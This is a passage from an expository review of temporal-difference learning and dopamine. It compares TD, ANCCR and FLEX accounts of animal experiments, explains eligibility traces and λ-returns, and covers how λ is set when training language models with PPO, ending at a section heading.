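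The data only partly support the paper's claim that rapid learners showed a more pronounced shift from feedback to cue. Their overall response to feedback did change more, but the response to the cue rose by about 1.6 microvolts in slow learners and only 0.7 in rapid ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rapid learners' reward positivity had already moved to the cue early in the first half. If so, their average response to the cue in that half should have been clearly higher than that of slow learners, but it was −2.6 microvolts against −2.8. People differ in these voltages for many reasons, so the comparison does not refute the suggestion, but it gives it little support. Averages over shorter runs of trials would test it better.

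### Cells that move and value that spreads

Some neurons in the hippocampus fire when an animal receives a reward, whereas its better-known place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location. *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the reward cells in seven mice over several weeks. The mice had to touch a square on a screen, remember its position during a delay, touch the other square and then run to the back of the box for strawberry milkshake.

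The researchers could follow 225 reward cells across daily sessions. In 47 of them (21%), the moment of strongest firing moved earlier over the sessions; about 5% would have done so by chance. Shifts to a later moment were no more common than expected by chance. In 28 of the 47 cells, the shift was large enough that the researchers classed them in later sessions as responding to the choice at the screen or to the run towards the milkshake. Across the whole population, the share of cells that responded to the reward fell with experience, and the share that responded to the events before it rose. Neither task difficulty nor changes in running speed explained the decline in cells that responded to the reward.

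These cells represented parts of the task, and the part they responded to changed. They did not signal whether the milkshake was better or worse than expected. Most of the reward cells showed no detectable shift. The change was also slow. The experimenters followed each of the 47 cells across ten sessions on average, whereas the dopamine peak in trained mice moved within a single day.

Yaghoubi and colleagues showed how a TD error could cause such a change. Their simulated animal moves through seven states to a reward in the eighth, and 1,000 simulated place cells represent its position. The TD error adjusts the values, as usual, but also the location to which each cell responds. The cells gather at the reward at first, then move back towards the screen as the error does. This backward movement happens only if the discount factor γ is above 0.1. Below that, the next state's value contributes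 almost nothing to the error, and the cells stay at the reward. The simulation shows only that TD learning could have produced the result in the mice. They also discuss a model in which cells learn to represent the states that are likely to come next. Some cells in that model also move backwards, but the number at the reward does not fall as it did in the mice.

If the account is right, the animal learns the states as well as their values. The worked examples so far kept the states fixed and let only their values change, but in these mice the cells that might serve as states were changing too.

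*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while rats searched for rewards in a maze whose layout changed. Dopamine rose as a rat ran towards a place where it might find a reward, in proportion to the value of each location along the way, so the researchers could track how those values changed with experience. Some changes spread progressively along the paths the rat had taken, as TD learning predicts. Others reached locations throughout the maze, apparently because the rat worked out their value from its knowledge of the layout. The basic TD rule cannot do that, because it changes the value of a state only after the learner has passed through it.

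## Other explanations of the shift in dopamine responses

The rats in the maze apparently worked out some values from what they knew of its layout. A monkey that has noticed that juice follows a light could likewise work out the light's value. Its dopamine neurons would then respond to the light without any prediction error having moved back through the delay between the light and the juice.

According to the TD account, dopamine neurons signal the TD error, and the brain learns value by bootstrapping. The first claim could be true without the second, because the neurons could signal the difference between successive values even if the animal had inferred those values from a mental map.

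Inference and bootstrapping differ most clearly when an animal learns about a later step without first passing through the earlier one. Suppose a rat knows that a corridor leads to a junction and that the junction leads to food. Someone then carries the rat straight to the junction, where it finds the food gone. A learner that only bootstraps would value the corridor as before until it next walked from there to the junction, but a learner with a map would expect no food as soon as it saw the corridor again. In the maze study, dopamine showed signs of both processes in the same animals, so neither is likely to be the whole explanation.

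### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) rejects the TD error itself and proposes that animals learn mainly by looking back. Predicting what will follow every sight and sound would take a great deal of effort. Rewards are rarer, so an animal could wait for one and then search its memory for what came before it.

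In the ANCCR model (pronounced "anchor", short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the learner keeps a fading memory of recent events. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner measures how strongly a cue is present in that memory and subtracts the cue's average presence across all times. A positive result means that the cue comes before rewards more often than expected by chance.

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to turn this backward-looking association into a prediction. Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times and food arrives 10 times, always after the tone. The tone came before 100% of the food deliveries. Multiplying that 100% by the ratio of food deliveries to tones, 10/100, gives a 10% chance of food after a tone. The learner combines the backward and forward associations into one score. If the score passes a threshold, the learner treats the tone as a cause of the food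 and looks for the tone's own causes.

According to ANCCR, dopamine signals how much an event warrants a causal explanation, given the causes the learner already knows. The response to the tone grows as the learner finds that the tone causes food. The response to the food shrinks because the tone now explains the food. The model does not divide the delay between tone and food into steps, and no signal moves through it.

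In simulations, ANCCR also reproduced blocking and the effect of reward probability on dopamine, so the classic experiments cannot distinguish it from TD learning. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens.

| Test | Prediction of a TD learner with conventional states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose arrives at random times, about every 12 seconds, in mice new to it | The response starts high and falls slightly | The response rose in every mouse |
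| The delay between a sound and sucrose changes from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the sound shrinks, and a dip appears at 3 seconds | The response did not change significantly, and there was no dip |
| Sucrose stops coming after the sound | The response to the sound disappears as licking stops | The response stayed positive well after licking stopped |
| One cue leads to a second cue, then to sucrose | The response to the second cue grows first | Both responses grew together, then separated |
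| Experimenters suppress dopamine from the second cue until the reward | The mice do not learn, and the first cue produces a dip | Every mouse learned, and the first cue produced a positive response |

The growing response to random sucrose is hard to explain with TD learning. A reward's TD error is largest when the reward is completely unexpected, so the error should not grow with experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests they did not need time to discover that sucrose was good.

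The longer delay is weaker evidence because the prediction depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9 per second, moving the reward from 3 to 9 seconds away reduces its value at the sound from 0.73 to 0.39. If γ is 0.99, the value falls only from 0.97 to 0.91, a drop that would be easy to miss. The missing dip at 3 seconds does not depend on γ in this way.

The two-cue result rules out only a learner that passes value back strictly one step at a time. Suppose the learner keeps an eligibility trace that halves at each step, so the error at the reward also corrects the first cue's value, by half as much as the second's. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, both cues produce an error of 0.25 on the second trial. On the fourth trial, the error is 0.69 at the first cue and 0.19 at the second. The two responses appear together and then diverge in size, as they did in the mice.

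A trace might also help with the suppression test, because the error at the reward could then update the first cue's value directly. But the trace would also pass back the negative errors caused by the suppression. The outcome would depend on the relative sizes of these errors, and in Jeong's simulations the TD learner failed the test.

Jeong and colleagues also looked for a response moving backwards through the 3-second delay and did not find one. Amo and colleagues found one with the same time between the start of the cue and the reward, so the length of the delay can't explain the disagreement.

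Jeong's team acknowledged that TD learning might fit their data with a different set of states. They saw this as a weakness, since a theory that allows any set of states is hard to refute. TD learning is easier to test if researchers can say in advance which states an animal should use.

### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

In one of the eleven tests, sucrose still followed every sound but also arrived without warning between trials, and the dopamine response to the sound fell. ANCCR predicts this because the sound now precedes a smaller share of the rewards. A TD learner that represents only the time between cue and reward predicts no change, because that period is unchanged.

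In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with an important control. They trained mice on an odour, A, that led to water 75% of the time. Odour A came on 40% of trials, an odour that never led to water came on 20%, and the remaining 40% were blank. Some mice then also received water without warning on 75% of the blank trials. Others received the same extra water, but with a new odour, C, before it.

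The mice that received the extra water without warning licked less after odour A. Those that smelled odour C first licked after odour A as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but much less in the group with odour C. (The paper's abstract describes the response in that group as unchanged, though the results report a small but significant fall.)

ANCCR cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. The model calculates how often odour A preceded a reward, then subtracts the odour's average presence. In both groups, about 30 rewards in every 100 trials followed odour A and another 30 came at other times, so odour A preceded about half the rewards. Its average presence was also nearly the same in both. Qian's team tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the pattern.

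TD learning can explain it if the learner also assigns a value to the time between trials. The error at odour A is γV(A) minus the value of the moment before, so the more valuable waiting is, the smaller the error. A simplified example shows why the warning matters. In this example, γ is 0.8, each step of waiting has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a trial, water comes three steps after an odour, and only the reward from the next trial counts.

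| Condition | Value of waiting | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Extra water after odour C | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Water that comes without warning could arrive on the next step, so it adds more to the value of waiting than water that follows odour C. Water that follows the odour is always at least a few steps away, and discounting reduces what it adds.

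Qian and colleagues favoured a model that divides the time between trials into an early period, when no trial is due, and a late one, when a trial could start at any moment. The mouse can't see which period it is in, but as time passes it becomes more confident that the late one has begun. The value of waiting therefore rises during the interval. A model that treated the whole interval as a single state matched the data only with an implausibly low discount factor. Another model, in which the mouse timed the interval perfectly, predicted a similar fall in both groups, which the data did not show.

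The mice's licking was separate evidence for the favoured model. Mice in the group with unannounced rewards stopped licking after the odour that never led to water, then slowly started again, as they should if they knew that the next reward was at least a trial away and expected it more as time passed. In the same group, mice that licked more just before odour A tended to have smaller dopamine responses to it, though this result was borderline, with eight mice.

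Qian's team had chosen these states by hand, so one could object that TD learning succeeds only because its supporters pick the right states afterwards. The team partly answered this objection by training small artificial neural networks, with at most 50 internal units, that received only the odours and rewards. The networks learned from the TD error, and their activity came to distinguish the early and late periods without anyone specifying those periods. The training method was not biologically realistic, but the results showed that suitable states can emerge from learning to predict reward.

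### A reply from the supporters of ANCCR

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argued that Qian's team had overlooked generalization between cues. If odours A and C both lead to water, a mouse may partly treat them as the same. When odour C comes before the extra rewards, every reward still follows an odour, which would protect the response to odour A. The mice in Qian's experiment learned about odour C quickly, which is consistent with this explanation.

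Adding generalization lets ANCCR fit the results, just as adding the right states lets TD learning fit them. A better test would change how similar the odours are. If generalization protects the response to A, the protection should weaken when C is very different from A. The TD explanation depends mainly on the time between odour C and the water.

The 2026 preprint also tested a new prediction. In ANCCR, a learner updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. Presenting a cue without reward should stop the animal from responding but leave the association intact. Erasing the association requires giving the animal rewards that don't follow the cue.

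The researchers trained mice on two sounds, each followed by sucrose half the time. They then stopped giving sucrose after the first sound until the mice no longer licked in response to it. During this stage, some mice heard only the first sound, while others also heard the second, which still led to sucrose. When both sounds later led to sucrose again, mice that had heard only the first sound started licking in response to it within a few trials. Mice that had heard both relearned the first sound as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

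In another group, rewards began to follow the second sound only after five daily sessions with the first sound alone. By then the mice had not responded to the first sound for more than two days, yet the later rewards still slowed the return of that response. A basic TD learner cannot produce this effect, because an error at a reward changes only the values of recently visited states. More elaborate models explain fast relearning by giving the animal one set of values for training and another for extinction. They predict that the later rewards would not affect the first sound's association.

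This is good evidence that rewards can alter memories of cues that are no longer present. But the experiment concerns how animals lose and recover an association, so it doesn't show how the dopamine response first reached the cue. A brain could also both store backward-looking associations and learn values by TD.

### Where the time steps come from

The usual TD model divides the time after each cue into separate steps. Jeong's team and the developers of a model called FLEX object to this. Before learning, the brain doesn't know which cues matter, so it would need a series of steps ready for every cue it might meet. With steps of a tenth of a second, a 3-second delay requires 30 steps per cue and a 10-minute delay requires 6,000.

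In FLEX, a model that Ian Cone, Claudia Clopath and Harel Shouval published in 2024, the brain learns the timing along with the association. Cells that respond to the cue gradually learn to stay active until the reward is due, and other cells learn to fire at that moment and cancel the dopamine response. Separately, the cue's connections to the dopamine neurons grow stronger. The dopamine response therefore grows at the cue and shrinks at the reward without passing through the times in between. The two changes can also happen at different speeds, so both responses may be large for a while. This cannot happen in the simple TD model, because the errors on each trial must add up to the same total.

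The moving response that Amo and colleagues recorded is evidence against FLEX as a complete account. The objection to ready-made time steps is still valid, but a TD learner could in principle learn its own steps, as Qian's networks did.

Another test by Jeong's team shows how much can depend on this choice. Every sound led to sucrose 3 seconds later, but the sounds came at random times, so a second sound sometimes came before the first sound's sucrose. If the second sound restarts the series of steps, the reward seems further away and the TD error is negative. The mice's dopamine response was positive, though weaker than usual. A learner that ran both series at once and added their predictions would also produce a positive error, because the second sound predicts another reward, but this would not so easily explain why the response was weaker.

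The interval between trials can also affect dopamine within a trial. Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal gets closer to a reward, a pattern known as a *ramp*. In the basic model, the TD error is zero during the approach once learning is complete. For the error to ramp, value must rise faster than discounting alone would make it, which can happen if the animal is unsure how close the reward is and corrects its estimate along the way. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps only when the interval between trials was short compared with the trial itself. Unlike a TD model that ignores this interval, ANCCR offers a reason for the dependence, because it sets the span of the learner's memory according to the time between rewards.

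*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If rewards come ten times less often, the mice need about a tenth as many, so the total time needed to learn stays about the same. In a TD model with a fixed learning rate α, the number of rewards needed would not change. A TD learner could adjust α in proportion to the gap, but the TD equations don't require this.

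### Dopamine in place of a reward

Natural rewards set off learning in many parts of the brain, so recordings alone can't show where the dopamine response at the cue comes from. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with dopamine alone. They made the fibres of dopamine neurons sensitive to light and, for each mouse, adjusted the light stimulation to release about as much dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as a drop of water would. Mice smelled an odour for one second, and the stimulation usually followed half a second after the odour ended.

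Over up to 30 days of training, five mice developed the three signs that Schultz had seen in monkeys. Dopamine rose when the odour came on and dipped when the researchers left out the expected stimulation. It also rose about an eighth less after stimulation that was predicted by the odour. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not show these changes. Recordings from single dopamine neurons also showed both the response to the odour and the dip when stimulation was left out.

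The dip and the response to the odour were each only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that this may be because they stimulated a small area on one side of the brain, or because a real reward supplies something else that learning needs.

They then looked at the neurons in the nucleus accumbens that receive the dopamine. Most belong to one of two types, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. With training, D1 neurons responded more strongly to the odour that led to stimulation, but D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself, which suggests that they represented value rather than reward.

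If D1 neurons represent value, the circuit between them and the dopamine neurons must turn value into a TD error. The researchers tested this by stimulating D1 neurons directly in mice that had not been trained on the odours. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped. When they increased the stimulation gradually and then stopped it, the rise was small and the dip at the end was large.

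Steady stimulation was the most informative. If dopamine followed only the change in value, it would return to its resting level while value stayed constant. The TD error, however, is slightly negative when value is constant because of discounting. For example, with value at 1 and γ at 0.9, it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Dopamine did settle below its resting level, and it fell further when the stimulation was stronger. The team also used the size of this drop to estimate γ. The simultaneous recordings of D1 neurons and dopamine came from only two mice, but 13 others showed the same pattern with four of the seven types of stimulation.

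D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, so the brief rise in dopamine was unexpected. Most likely, they inhibit other inhibitory neurons, which releases the dopamine neurons from inhibition, and a slower pathway then suppresses the dopamine neurons. The fast increase and delayed decrease would together subtract earlier value from present value.

The team also tested the circuit with real water rewards by temporarily silencing the nucleus accumbens in six trained mice. The dopamine response to the odour fell and the response to expected water rose, while the response to unexpected water did not change. These results fit a loss of learned value. But a mouse that expects less water should also show a smaller dip in dopamine when the water doesn't come, and the dip did not change significantly.

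In an earlier experiment that led to a different conclusion, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, paired a flash of light with stimulation of dopamine neurons. After five sessions of about 150 trials each, ten mice that received stimulation about the size of a reward response showed no dopamine response to the flash. Seven mice that received much larger stimulation showed a dopamine response to the flash but no dip when the stimulation was omitted.

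The absence of a response in the first ten mice may not contradict Campbell's result. In mice learning about real rewards in the same study, the dopamine response to a reward was about 1 on the researchers' scale. A response 5% as large would be 0.05, while the response to the flash averaged 0.0, with a standard error of 0.2. An effect as small as Campbell's could therefore have gone undetected. The missing dip after large stimulation is a more serious disagreement. The experiments also differed in the cue, the length of training and the place of stimulation, and any of these might matter.

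Coddington and colleagues proposed that dopamine normally controls how much an animal learns from each trial, while another signal determines what it learns. To test this, they roughly doubled the dopamine response to real rewards on selected trials. Mice that received the extra dopamine only on trials when they licked before the reward ended up licking less before rewards than mice that received it only on trials when they did not. If dopamine simply reinforced the preceding action, they should have licked more. When the stimulation after licking was much larger, the mice did lick more. Stimulating dopamine more strongly than a natural reward does may therefore make it look more like an error signal than it normally is.

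Campbell's experiments show that the brain has a circuit able to compute a TD error from value. Bootstrapping also requires the error at one cue to drive learning about an earlier cue. The experiments don't show this, because the stimulation came soon enough after the odour to strengthen the odour response directly, and no earlier cue predicted the odour.

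## Eligibility traces: crediting earlier events directly

In Campbell's experiment, the stimulation began half a second after the odour ended, so something in the brain must have bridged the gap. A chain of short time steps could do this, with each step passing value to the one before. The brain could also keep a fading record of the odour and change the odour's value directly when the dopamine arrives. In TD learning, this record is called the *eligibility trace*.

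### Marking recent states

Whenever the learner visits a state s, it adds 1 to that state's trace, e(s). At each later step, every trace shrinks by the factor γλ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Each TD error then corrects the value of every state in proportion to its trace:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

This method is TD(λ). At λ = 0, only the state the learner has just left has a trace, so the method reduces to the simple rule in the three-state example. At λ = 1, traces fade only through discounting.

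In the first trial of that example, α is again 0.5 and there is no discounting. With λ at 0.9, the trace when the reward arrives is 1 for the late wait, 0.9 for the early wait and 0.81 for the light. The error of 1 therefore raises the values of the late wait, the early wait and the light to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405.

| λ | Values after trial 1 (light, early wait, late wait) | Errors on trial 4 (light, early wait, late wait, reward) | Share of the error between light and reward |
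|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.125 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.0375, 0.0375, 0.125 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.875, 0, 0, 0.125 | 0% |

The sliding stage shrinks as λ rises and disappears at λ = 1, where the learner behaves exactly like the Monte Carlo learner. The error at the reward is the same in every row because the late wait comes directly before the reward, so the learner needs no trace to update its value.

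### The same rule, looking forward

There is a second way to describe TD(λ), which starts from the state and asks what target its value should move towards. The target could be the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It could also be the next two rewards plus the discounted value of the state after them, and so on up to the full return. These are the one-step return G₁, the two-step return G₂ and their successors. The *λ-return* is a weighted average of them all:

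(1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

The full return, which runs to the end of the trial, gets all the remaining weight. For the light on the first trial, with λ at 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09 and the full return 0.81. The one-step and two-step returns are both 0, because the waits have no value yet, and the full return is 1. The λ-return is therefore 0.81, and moving the light's value halfway towards it gives 0.405, the same value the trace gave.

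The two descriptions agree because an n-step return equals the state's current value plus the next n TD errors, each discounted for its delay. The values in between cancel, as they did when the errors of a whole trial added up to the reward. The first error is part of every one of these returns, so it has a weight of 1. The second is missing only from the one-step return, which has a weight of 1 − λ, so the second error has a weight of λ. The third has a weight of λ². With discounting, the error k steps after the first has a weight of (γλ)^k, which is also the height of the trace k steps after the visit.

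A learner using the λ-return would have to wait for later events before correcting a value, whereas a learner with traces makes the same correction in instalments as they occur. The totals match exactly in the three-state example, where each state occurs once per trial. If a state recurs within a trial, its value may change partway through, and the totals then match only approximately.

### Faster arrival at the same values

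In a learner that keeps a separate value for each state, λ changes how quickly value reaches early states, but the learned values settle at the correct ones for any λ. Once all the values are correct, the one-step, two-step and full returns from a state have the same average. Any weighted mixture of them has that average too, so updates no longer change the values on average.

The difference in speed can be very large. For a state k steps before the reward, value arrives after an average of

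[1 + (k − 1)(1 − λ)]/α trials

if each gain in value counts by the trial on which it occurs. At λ = 0 this is k/α, as before. With twenty steps and α at 0.1, the average is 200 trials at λ = 0, 105 at λ = 0.5, 29 at λ = 0.9 and 10 at λ = 1. After 50 trials without discounting, the first of the twenty states is worth 0.995 if λ is 1 and less than a millionth if λ is 0. With enough further training, both learners give it a value of 1.

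Setting λ to 0 therefore delays the spread of value but does not limit how far it eventually spreads. A designer could do this deliberately, and the delay would be longer if the learner went through the same sequence less often. The value a distant state ends up with depends on the discount factor γ.

### When states share features

The result changes if the learner can't store a separate value for every state. Most learners with many possible states compute value from features that several states share, so correcting one state's value also changes the values of others.

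In the earlier example of the red and green lights, only red leads to reward, but at λ = 0 both lights settle at 0.5, the value of the wait they share. More training would not help, because 0.5 is already the best single value for a wait that can follow either light. With a trace, each light's value is also updated directly from the outcome. Its target is then (1 − λ) × 0.5 plus λ times the reward, so if λ is 0.9, red settles at 0.95 and green at 0.05. At λ = 1, they settle at the correct values, 1 and 0.

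In this example, a shorter trace lets value spread to a cue that never leads to reward, so a low λ is not always the more cautious setting.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, worked out how large such errors can become. They studied learners that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as in the account of blocking. If some set of weights gives the correct values, TD(λ) finds it for every λ. If no set does, there is still a best approximation, and TD(λ) may settle somewhere else. In a shorter conference paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave the limit on its error as the error of the best approximation multiplied by at most

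(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this factor is 10 at λ = 0, 1.9 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1, so at λ = 1 the learner reaches the best approximation its features allow. The error measure gives more weight to states the learner visits often. The factor is an upper limit, and the actual error at a low λ may be much smaller.

The proof requires that the learner update states in the order it experiences them and that its values be weighted sums of fixed features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear learner whose estimates grow without limit, though they called the example somewhat contrived and did not know whether the same could happen in ordinary neural networks. For a brain or a deep network, the bound can guide expectations about the direction of the effect but does not guarantee its size.

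### A stray event before the reward

Long traces also give credit to coincidental events. Suppose that on the monkey's first trial, a door slams two steps before the juice, and the learner treats the slam as a separate state that replaces the early wait. At λ = 0, the slam gains no value on that trial because the next state still has a value of zero. At λ = 0.9, it gains a value of 0.45 on the same trial.

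The door then slams several more times with no juice afterwards. Each slam produces a negative error equal in size to the slam's current value, so with α at 0.5 the value halves each time, to 0.225, 0.113, 0.056 and 0.028. The learner can correct its mistake only when the door slams again, so if it never does, the value stays at 0.45 indefinitely.

It would be easy to conclude that a learner without traces is safe from coincidences. It is safe only while the surrounding states have no value. If the door first slams on the fifth trial, the late wait that follows is already worth 0.9375, and a learner with λ at 0 gives the slam a value of 0.47 immediately. (In a learner that adds up the contributions of light and slam, blocking would leave the slam with little credit by then.)

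The same problem arises with actions. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a baby that reaches for its bottle three times, about a second per attempt, and succeeds only on the third. If the trace fades to 37% in one second, the second attempt gets 37% as much credit as the successful one and the first gets 14%. If the same fading takes ten seconds, the failed attempts get 90% and 82%, and the baby learns the wrong movements nearly as well as the right one. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it may be gone before the milk arrives. Gerstner and colleagues concluded that a trace for learning simple actions should last about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

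### Steady targets and accurate targets

Choosing λ means trading off two sources of error. Suppose a new cue always leads to a familiar state, after which a reward of 1 arrives half the time. The cue's correct value is 0.5. At λ = 1, its target is 1 on some trials and 0 on others, which is right on average but scatters widely. At λ = 0, its target is the value the learner has stored for the familiar state, which is correct every time if that value is 0.5 but too high by 0.3 every time if it is 0.8. With a stored value of 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the target is either 0.9 or 0.4, so it scatters half as much as at λ = 1 and is too high by 0.15 on average.

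Statisticians call the scatter *variance* and the consistent error *bias*. A small learning rate averages out the variance but does not reduce the bias. If the learner stores a separate value for each state, the bias fades as the familiar state's own value improves, but if states share features, the bias can be permanent, as it is for the green light.

This is why people still use values of λ below 1, even though Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound is tightest at 1. They noted that in experiments going back to 1988, learning was often faster with a lower λ.

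### Setting λ for language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have to make this choice for very long sequences. The model writes an answer as a series of *tokens*, short pieces of text, and in reasoning tasks it usually receives a reward only at the end. In a common method called PPO, a second network, the *critic*, predicts the reward from the unfinished answer. This prediction is a value, so each new token produces a TD error. PPO adjusts a token's probability according to that error and the later ones, weighted by λ as in the λ-return. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a smaller λ reduces variance but adds bias from the critic.

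*TPPO* (2026) explains that, without discounting, an error k tokens later has a weight of λ^k, so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on nearby changes in value. At λ = 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, and many answers run to thousands of tokens. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributed part of PPO's poor performance on long answers to this decay and recommended training the critic with λ = 1, which makes it a Monte Carlo learner. *VAPO* (2025) adopted the same approach, which sets λ = 1 for the critic but allows a lower value, such as 0.95, for the model that writes the answers.

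Even values of λ very close to 1 can behave differently from 1. *Le Critique* (2026) used λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token answer with about 40% of the final signal, whereas 0.99 would leave almost none. *Le Critique* warns that developers who try only a few widely spaced values can easily miss such values. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which applied eligibility traces to tokens, compared 0.98 and 0.99, and its best configurations used 0.99.

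*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compared three ways of setting λ while keeping the critic's λ at 1. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on separate validation problems declined markedly. Setting λ to 1 avoided this decline but slowed training. The best compromise was to set λ to 1 − 1/(0.4L), where L is the length of the answer in tokens. This gives 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.9997 for 8,000, and in both cases the final error reaches the first token with about 8% of its weight.

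The decline at 0.99 would be expected if the critic's consistent errors were steering the early tokens, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. λ is set per token, so its effect depends on how many tokens it has to cover. Likewise, a value of λ for the brain means little without the length of a time step.

### Rats that responded to the cue and the reward

The first strong evidence for eligibility traces in the dopamine system came from recordings in rats. In *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning*, Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) recorded single neurons while the rats were first learning that one or two cues, usually tones, led to sweetened water. They used drugs to confirm that 24 of the neurons, from 11 rats, were dopamine neurons.

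Of 11 neurons that Pan's team recorded during learning, 8 developed a response to the cues, often within a few trials. From the start, this response came less than a tenth of a second after the tone began, and the team did not see it move gradually back from the time of the reward. All the neurons recorded early in training kept responding to the water after the response to the cue appeared. The response to predicted water disappeared only after many more sessions. When two cues came in sequence, the neurons responded to both.

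The simple model with λ = 0 predicts none of this. With λ = 0.9, the three-state learner already has an error of 0.405 at the light on the second trial, while the error at the reward is still 0.5.

Pan and colleagues ran a TD model with two cues, the second 10 steps after the first, and a reward 5 steps after the second cue. With λ = 0 and α = 0.05, the error moved back gradually and the responses to cue and reward did not overlap. With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.005, the model reproduced the recordings, including the lasting response to the second cue. When λ was below about 0.6, the error moved back whatever the learning rate. The low learning rate mattered because it made the period with both responses last hundreds of trials.

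These numbers depend on how the model divides time, as Pan's team acknowledged. A learner without a trace also shows overlapping responses to cue and reward if it treats the whole delay as one state. The recordings therefore count against a model with many short steps and no trace, but don't rule out other combinations. They are also consistent with the moving response that Amo and colleagues later found in mice, since a learner with λ between 0 and 1 still sends part of the error through the delay.

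In the version with half-second tones, the water came 1.5 seconds after the first tone began, so each of the model's 15 steps represents a tenth of a second. A λ of 0.9 then leaves about 35% of the trace after one second. With two-second tones, the trace would take four seconds to fade that far at the same λ. Pan and colleagues suggested that biologists could look for traces lasting seconds in the brain.

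### Traces at the synapse

Most of the direct evidence came after 2013. In the mechanism that Gerstner and colleagues review, a synapse acquires a temporary chemical flag when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The flag alone does not change the connection's strength, but if dopamine or a similar messenger arrives before the flag fades, the strength changes by an amount that depends on both the flag and the messenger. The rule has the same form as TD(λ), with the flag as the trace and dopamine as the error.

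In an experiment on the striatum, Yagishita and colleagues activated single synapses for one second and stimulated dopamine fibres at different times. A synapse grew if the dopamine came during that second or up to about a second afterwards. Dopamine two seconds early or four seconds late had no effect. This time window is longer in other parts of the brain.

| Region | Messenger | Delay that still worked | Delay that was too long |
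|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex, weakening | Serotonin | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, tested whether synapses in a learning animal behave like those in a dish. They gave mice a half-second tone and delivered water straight to their mouths. Over a session of 200 trials, mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came up to one second after the tone began, but not if it came before the tone or two seconds after the tone began. Synapses in the nucleus accumbens need a particular enzyme for this kind of change. Blocking the enzyme there prevented the learning, but blocking it in the prefrontal cortex did not.

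The team then replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the fibres that enter the nucleus accumbens, and found the same one-second window. That makes it unlikely that a delay or a longer record upstream had set the limit. But trace length can't be the only limit on learning in this task. In a separate test, tones of one to four seconds lasted until the water arrived, leaving no gap to bridge, and none produced a statistically significant effect. The groups were small, so this result is hard to interpret.

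*The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* (Zhang, Dufour and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar window outside the striatum, in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain that sends signals to dopamine neurons. Zhang and colleagues paired a flash of light with electrical stimulation of the dopamine regions 60 times, mostly in anaesthetised rats. The deep layers of the superior colliculus began to respond strongly to the flash when the stimulation came one second later. The effect was intermediate at two seconds and much weaker at three. Zhang and colleagues put the length of the trace at under two seconds, but cautioned that longer delays might work in awake animals or with more than 60 pairings.

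Blocking dopamine receptors in the superior colliculus of four mice reduced the response of dopamine fibres in the striatum to about 31% of its usual size when the mice saw a flash of light. So part of the dopamine response to a visual cue may depend on learning that happens before the signal reaches the striatum.

### Learning across tens of seconds

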